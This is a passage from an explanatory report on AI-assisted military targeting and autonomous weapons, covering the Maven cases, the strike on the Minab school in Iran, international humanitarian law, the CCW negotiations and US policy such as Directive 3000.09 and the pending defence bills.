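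The figures rest largely on the experience of people who make and use the drones, not on a published trial with the same pilots, targets and jamming. They also count hits on whatever the pilot marked. If the pilot marks a civilian van by mistake, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Evidence that drones choose their own targets is weaker. The developers of a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout told New Scientist in 2023 that it had attacked without an operator on a small scale, but their statement is the only evidence for this. The claim that Russia's V2U drones are fully autonomous is an inference from their components, which don't show how a drone selected its last target.

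Official statements about robots are also easy to misread as evidence of autonomy. Küsters and Conradie report that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukrainian forces had seized an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, and had carried out more than 22,000 robotic missions in three months. "Robotic" here means that no soldier was on board, and people may have steered every machine by remote control.

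Ukraine also received a basic version of Maven to help it recognise Russian vehicles, people and buildings. According to Airwars, the results were mixed, and snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to make Maven less accurate. The resulting mistakes are ordinary model errors, and an analyst with the original image has some chance of catching them.

### Maven before the Iran war

The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video. Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. They think this change should have prompted a new legal review.

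*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, the only survivor, the vehicle was carrying him and two friends, all farm workers, home from an olive press. Barakat lost an arm, and his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

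If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. It could not tell that the men inside had been pressing olives and were eating pumpkin seeds. Somebody then judged, during a raid and with little time, that the detected vehicle was a threat. Calling this an AI error would hide that human judgement, which was the step that most needed checking.

The role of AI is even less certain in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024. The US military confirmed that it killed a civilian in that night's strikes, and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. AI's part in his death is inferred from a public statement by Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, that machine learning helped to identify targets for the wave of more than 85 strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi,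 a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was among the strikes Moore had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and has so far found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Without a record of that technology's role, a military can't learn from its software's mistakes or show when the software was not at fault.

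### Iran and the school in Minab

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military used AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, or one target every 2.9 minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed the declaration. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so the 2.9 minutes isn't the review time per target. By the end of the first month, the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

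Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates, ranked the targets by importance and helped evaluate strikes afterwards (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawyers and commanders still had to sign off on each target.

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor put the final toll at 156, and Iranian state media had earlier reported higher numbers. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Staff had called parents to collect their children because the war had started, and some of the parents were also killed.

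Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on a school in Iran. According to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026), a New York Times report based on unnamed officials, a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible. Central Command had built the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building as military. Satellite images independently confirm that the label was wrong. They show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016, that watchtowers were gone, and that the school had public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

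An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery never reached the people who developed targets (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The evidence for hurried review also comes from unnamed sources. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts to re-verify old intelligence were built into the target-development platform. If these reports are right, very simple software that compares the date on a file with today's date gave the right warning,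 and people overrode it. This is the clearest sign in the Iran reporting that automated checks could reduce harm, and the check did not involve generative AI.

There is no comparable evidence of model error. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude, working inside Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack essay and a Guardian article, which are too little to support the claim. The Guardian headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is more worrying. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. Another source said planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it wasn't clear whether the school was one of them.

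The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, though it also describes the school as having been added to an AI-generated list. Both could be true. Maven might have copied the old label accurately and then ranked the building high enough for someone to strike it on the first day. The model would have made no error of its own, but it would have hastened a strike based on an old mistake. This is a guess that could be checked against the logs.

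No source here suggests that commanders knew about the pupils and accepted their deaths under permissive rules. The AP's official said that target developers did not know the building was a school. Policy may still have contributed indirectly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that worked on updating the lists of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led one of its branches, told the AP on the record that staff knew the list was out of date. It is unknown whether a current list would have included this school, but keeping the list current was the obvious way to catch the error.

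The Pentagon has confirmed very little of this. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to hold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November, after the elections, that the findings were still unreleased. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

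### Compared with what?

Most of these cases became known because somebody died. When a reviewer rejects a bad target, there is no strike for Airwars to investigate. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal from more disasters about how AI-assisted targeting fails, but very little about how often it does.

Former commanders see a benefit in AI. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Some of that information might have shown that a building was a school. Küsters and Conradie reply that there is no evidence that AI has reduced civilian casualties in practice, and Shabibi says the same of Maven. They are right, but this doesn't mean that AI has increased casualties. Shabibi's headline, that deaths rose when the US military adopted AI, doesn't show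 that AI was the cause, because deaths can also rise when fighting moves into a city or a new commander loosens the rules.

People also make terrible mistakes without AI, as the gunship crew in Kunduz did when it identified the wrong building. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. On that view, a slower staff with the same old file on Minab might still have bombed the school. But it might also have used the extra days to look at a recent photograph and seen the sports field.

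The answer can also depend on what one counts. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 500 sites in a week and 2% of them are civilian, for a total of ten mistakes. With AI it strikes 2,000 sites and 1% are civilian, for a total of 20. Each strike is half as likely to hit a civilian site, but twice as many civilian sites are hit that week. Whether AI helped then depends on whether the army would have struck the other 1,500 sites anyway, perhaps over the following month.

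A fair comparison would need strikes prepared with Maven and strikes prepared without it, all from the same war, on similar targets, under the same rules of engagement and with the same time for review. Even within the Iran campaign, strikes from different months may not be comparable. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and newly found targets may well be harder to verify than those planners had studied for years.

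The army could test staff with and without the software on old target files whose true contents it now knows. This would measure mistakes in review, but not the effect of the pressure commanders are under on the first day of a war. To study real strikes, the military would have to record whether AI proposed each target, ranked it or had no part in it. Central Command said it couldn't tell which of these applied in al-Rawi's case.

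## What does international law require, and what have states agreed?

International humanitarian law places duties on states and people, and those duties apply whatever software they use. The law protects a school from attack whether its coordinates came from Maven, an old file or a hand-marked map. Whether the strike on the school in Minab was unlawful therefore depends less on AI than on what the planners knew, what they could have checked, and whether they checked it.

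Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined it, but its core rules on attacks are widely accepted as customary law, which binds all states. The treaty's drafters took for granted that people would choose targets, so they had little reason to say whether a person must carry out each task or only ensure the right result.

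### Who has to do the checking?

The rule of distinction requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. If the rule concerns only the result, using a Harpy that strikes only enemy radars complies with it, even though nobody chose the particular radar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, reads the rules on attacks more strictly. It says people must decide whether an attack is lawful, a decision that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The wording of the distinction rule fits the first reading slightly better, because it places the duty on the parties to a conflict and not on the operator of a weapon.

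Proportionality is harder to treat as a rule about outcomes. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the test is what was expected, an attack that hurts nobody can still break the rule, and one that kills civilians whom nobody could have foreseen may not. A person or a program has to estimate the harm and the advantage, then weigh civilian lives against military gain. On one reading, only a person can do that, because it is a value judgement. On the other, a commander could set a limit on expected harm beforehand and let a program apply it. But a fixed limit, like the 15 or 20 deaths that Abraham's sources described in Gaza, doesn't account for the military advantage of a particular strike.

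The duty to take precautions comes closest to specifying a person, because Article 57 of the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is that target. The last task is needed because mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets, but a sensor can mistake a civilian van for one.

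Before launching a Harpy, people decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, store the signals to look for, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then gathers information, checks it for a match and selects one radar. Nobody can confirm that particular radar as a target before launch, because the weapon has not found it yet. Sari concludes that people must be responsible for verification but that a machine may perform parts of it.

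The ICRC avoids the problem by treating the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. Sari objects that the user has no particular target to verify at that point. If people must make every legal decision before launch, and some decisions are possible only afterwards, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw.

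In practice, the two views may be closer than this suggests, because under either one, the legality of an attack depends heavily on limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Suppose a weapon recognises 90% of rocket launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. Around a town with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, it would match 9 launchers and 2 lorries, so 18% of its matches would be civilian. In desert with 10 launchers and 20 lorries, about 0.2% would be civilian. A commander has a much better basis for approving the desert search in advance, although the weapon and its settings are identical.

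If a judgement is still needed after launch, Sari sees three options. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which slows the attack and is impossible if jamming has cut the link. It can make the judgement itself, but Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, which is technically the easiest option but makes the weapon much less useful.

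### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 applies at an earlier stage, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, but doesn't have to guarantee that it will never cause unlawful harm. The article doesn't specify who must make the assessment, so on a minimal reading any procedure that produces an answer is enough. On a stricter reading, qualified people must examine the evidence, because a state hasn't determined anything about a model whose behaviour nobody there has tested or understood. States don't have to publish their reviews under the article, so outsiders can't easily tell which reading a state follows.

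Decision-support systems can fall outside this review because they don't apply force. Maven produces a list of possible targets, a person decides whether to strike, and the strike uses an ordinary bomb that passed review years ago. A state can therefore class the software as an office tool rather than a weapon. It can also buy software for one purpose and later use it for another, as when operators began using Maven, originally a video analysis tool, for targeting.

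The counterargument is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a new way of choosing thousands of targets looks a lot like a method. This reading better fits the article's purpose, since an error in the target list can kill as surely as an error in the bomb's guidance. But states have not agreed on any text that settles the question. Review also has limits, because reviewers examining software such as Lavender can't foresee that a commander will allow 20 seconds to check each name.

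### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations. A 2023 mandate, recorded by the United Nations (2025), required the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group did so on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

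The group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect and without intervention by an operator. The wording comes from *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, who calls the description a mixed success.

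One dispute was about the word "lethal". In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, Singapore wanted the word to cover only weapons designed to kill. Norway objected that this would leave only weapons aimed at people. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded before adoption that the group had rejected tests based on a weapon's purpose. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that meeting, he said that what matters is what a system can do. An anti-tank weapon that can kill a crew therefore counts, even if its designers meant it only to destroy the tank.

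Whether a weapon fits the description depends on how it is used as well as what it can do. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time of attack, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The American delegation had explained the same distinction in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), which treats a missile as semi-autonomous when it is fired at a tank the operator has picked, but as autonomous when it is sent to find a tank itself. Ukrainian drones that finish the flight alone would mostly fall outside the description, because the pilot has already marked the target.

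The exclusion also covers a "specific group of targets", and the chair gave the example of a particular formation that personnel have identified. A category such as "tanks" doesn't qualify. Tan's example of a drone swarm shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. The brigade chose the tank formation, but once the tanks scatter, the swarm is selecting targets within a category. The chair's explanation doesn't specify when an attack on a specific group becomes an attack on a category.

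The list of three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage", may offer another loophole. A state might argue that a weapon which selects and engages targets by itself isn't autonomous if a person helped identify them. Sari would drop "identify", since choosing a target already involves identifying it. The group removed the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. By March 2026, RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, saw consensus emerging to include it but continuing disagreement about how.

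### What changed after the December draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, best shows how the text developed. Several of its provisions were stronger.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon and components | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Weapons that can't comply with the law | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring them, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph deleted |
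| Unpredictable weapons | No use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires | No ban on unpredictable weapons, according to the ICRC |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction gone from the July draft |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, a built-in way to destroy or disable itself, or both | Deactivation or neutralisation where feasible |

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may widen the description. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the two aren't functionally integrated, but they might still operate together. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the set of components that makes up the weapon could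 change from one attack to the next. States might then have to review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

The day before adoption, In den Bosch explained why the language on manufacture and transfer had been deleted. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. The deletion removes a clear statement that states shouldn't build or sell unlawful weapons, though it doesn't make those weapons lawful. The statement matters because a ban on use becomes relevant only once somebody has the weapon.

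### Human judgement and control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this wording, a naval gun firing at incoming missiles in open sea, with seconds to react, might need only preset limits and a person able to switch it off. If a drone circles a town for an hour, there is time to seek human approval. The draft left states to decide when one kind of control is no longer enough, and delegations repeatedly complained that the phrase was vague.

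It did say that states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone can stop the weapon. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A drone could then reroute around a storm but couldn't add lorries to a target list that contained only tanks.

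The adopted report keeps much of this. According to 日本時事新聞, it calls for responsible human command and control, suitable limits on the scale of operations, target types, duration and area, and measures against biased data and automation bias. It also affirms that responsibility can't pass to a machine. None of the limits is numerical, so a state could consider either a ten-minute search of two square kilometres or a day-long search of 2,000 square kilometres suitably limited.

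The draft also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which raises the same dispute as Article 57. The phrase could mean that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must make it. Sari argues for the first meaning, because the second would rule out every weapon that picks its own targets. Turkey supported the report on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct human control and creates no new legal duties. It also read "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already has. This is one state's reading, but it shows that some governments thought they were conceding little.

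### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond the existing rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Its main argument is that such a weapon would have to recognise civilians as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using one wouldn't carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

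All other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects become lawful targets through their use, location or purpose, and can lose that status when these change. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A tank remains a military object all day, so a stored description of it is less likely to go out of date.

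This restriction would deal well with objects whose use changes, but less well with mistaken identity. A weapon whose classifier mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher will still attack the lorry, because the rule limits what the weapon may look for but does not ensure that it identifies objects correctly. The restriction also would not have protected the British Tornado that Patriot shot down, which was a military object by nature but on the same side.

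Neither proposal would have applied to Lavender's lists or the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved those targets. The ICRC's rules would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon to search for the school, but a commander could still have sent a missile to its coordinates, subject to the ordinary duty to verify them.

States didn't adopt the ban on weapons aimed at people. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later observed that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles.

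### Navigation and decision support

The elements affect navigation mainly through the limit on area. They don't set a standard for how accurately a weapon must determine its position, though a drone that can't do this accurately can't reliably stay within a geographical limit. An earlier draft, which the ICRC discusses, required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It didn't include navigation among those functions, although a position error can send a weapon to the wrong building. Turkey stated that the provision on mission parameters doesn't prevent autonomous navigation within limits a person has authorised. This reading seems sensible, since a jammed drone has to steer itself, but it leaves the accuracy of the steering to general duties of testing and precaution.

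An unarmed scout drone isn't an autonomous weapon by itself. If it sent coordinates straight to an armed drone that attacked without a person in between, the two might fit the description because they would be "operating together". If an analyst between them had to approve each target, they probably wouldn't fit it.

Decision support falls outside for the same reason: a person chooses the target, even if software proposed it and the person had 20 seconds to decide. The report doesn't define how much thought counts as human intervention. It asks for protection against automation bias in autonomous weapons, but most experiments on automation bias involve people deciding whether to accept a machine's advice, as they do in decision support. The general law of war still applies to decision support, but a state could follow all the elements without changing how it runs its target lists.

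### Geneva, November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do with it. More than 70 states already considered the elements a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch was less satisfied with the text but still called it a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

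Votes at the UN General Assembly suggested even wider support. In November 2025, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking CCW members to complete the elements with a view to future negotiation. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the count. On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The committee can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the CCW needs consensus.

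A vote for the resolution didn't commit a government to a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the campaign counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol within a year.

Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that existing law fully applies, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred a non-binding document, which it argued states could update more easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger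 to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

These countries had nonetheless helped the expert group reach consensus. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggests that opponents of a treaty wanted to keep the issue inside the CCW without making real progress towards regulation. This is an inference about their motives, though Russia did tell the September meeting that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive.

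Press accounts of the result differ. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that the talks collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November because of Russian objections. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presents the same night's outcome as a step towards a pact. Jurist holds both the United States and Russia responsible. The adopted final document, which 日本時事新聞 used for its report, shows what states agreed to but doesn't name the states that objected, so it can't establish who blocked a treaty mandate.

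| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

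The conference endorsed the elements and told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Its president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The group must consider how existing law applies, what would help states implement it, and whether the law needs further development. Its report must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

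"Collapse" therefore accurately describes the attempt to start treaty negotiations, but it is too strong a word for the talks as a whole. Their mandate has moved from collecting elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, which is fair given what most states wanted, though the new mandate is also a significant step forward from the old one, as the Swiss government said.

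The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a recommendation for a binding protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that join it. The CCW's 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026.

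## What do national rules require, and who sets them?

The UN expert group won't report until 2028, so for now the detailed rules on designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons come from individual states. The United States has published one of the fullest sets in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive is an internal policy signed by the deputy secretary of defense, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

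### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, if they meet its conditions. It therefore doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it.

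The human judgment can come before the weapon selects a target. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in *The NDAA* (2026), quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who studies a stretch of desert and launches a weapon to find and strike radars there can therefore comply without seeing the radar it hits.

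The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Like the UN draft's phrase "context-appropriate", the word lets the rule fit different situations, but it also makes the rule hard to break. A commander must use the weapon with appropriate care and follow the law of war, but the directive doesn't specify how much the commander must know about the area or how recent that knowledge must be.

Its procedures are more definite. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

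Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they protect uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. All of these except the semi-autonomous weapons must target equipment, not people. The rules appear to apply to the kinds of system described earlier as follows.

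| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes its flight to a tank the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to find and attack any tank in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy-type weapon that hunts radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship, with an operator who can stop it | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Software that recommends buildings to strike | Not a weapon | Directive doesn't apply |

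A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode defending a staffed base would normally be exempt too, although a Patriot in that mode shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003. The exemption covers only the senior review, so exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

The directive requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour, confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI, and check that safety features still work after a software change. The operator's controls must show the weapon's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a navigation error counts as a weapon failure even if the weapon recognised its target correctly.

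A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for this. If an army takes an image classifier trained on desert pictures and retrains it on pictures of snow, officials have to decide whether the result is a routine update or a new weapon.

The directive also accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability. It sets no fixed maximum time or area for an attack, but a weapon must complete its attack within limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

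### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover Maven or an unarmed scout drone that reports the wrong coordinates.

The directive is also lenient towards software inside a weapon, as long as a person makes the final choice. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds possible targets, alerts the operator to them, ranks the selected ones and times the shot. Under the directive, an operator selects a target whether they accept the first suggestion after 20 seconds or study the original video for 12 minutes.

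The directive can help stop a weapon from departing from its commander's intentions, but a deeper gap is that it does little when those intentions are based on wrong information. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If the reporting on Minab is right, planners did intend to hit that building, because an old record labelled it as military. A missile that flew exactly to the building's coordinates would have worked as designed, and the strike would not meet the directive's definition.

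Other rules partly cover decision support. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require all its AI capabilities to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to Basumallik and colleagues, requires a Pentagon team to write a standard assessment framework for AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major systems by January 2028.

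A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Targeting software with 50 expert users could fall below that threshold, even if its mistakes were far more dangerous than those of an office chatbot with 100,000 users. Congress also set no minimum accuracy for systems to meet in the assessment.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want a further notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Without one, a temporary waiver could continue for years while Congress had only the original estimate.

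### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a yearly review.

As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The department may have issued a new version without releasing it. If so, the congressional defence committees should know, because a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief them within 30 days of any change.

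NSPM-11 offers conflicting evidence about what an update would contain. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and it mentions human oversight only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Read strictly, this requirement would be a problem for a Harpy, because nobody can correct the weapon after launch. The words "as needed" probably allow the Pentagon to approve such a weapon anyway.

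The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and a separate policy, due at the same time as the first, on the governance of AI in national security systems. The policy and testing methods could cover the targeting software that the directive omits. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but it doesn't specify what a commander must check before using an AI-generated target.

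### What the bills would change

A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to rewrite or waive than its own directive. Several members of Congress introduced bills in June 2026, and both chambers put provisions on autonomous weapons into their versions of the annual defence authorisation act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This goes further than the directive, which only requires weapons to allow that judgment. Systems would also have to let people supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe. For each target selection, systems would have to record the data and logic behind it.

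The committee wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could supply some of the evidence missing from recent wars. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would oversee the testing.

To preserve human authority over lethal force, Senator Mark Kelly added a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force to the defense bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association traces most of the Senate text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring human approval, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses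 its own targets.

The Senate version also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it prohibits AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still bypass the senior review.

The shorter House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. It covers both AI-enabled and autonomous systems but leaves most of the substance to the department.

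Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is much stricter. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, which would make it harder to shift the blame to a junior operator.

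But a senior commander can't personally study every target, especially at the pace of the Iran campaign's first days. In practice, the commander would have to approve classes of engagement, and the bill doesn't limit how broad a class can be.

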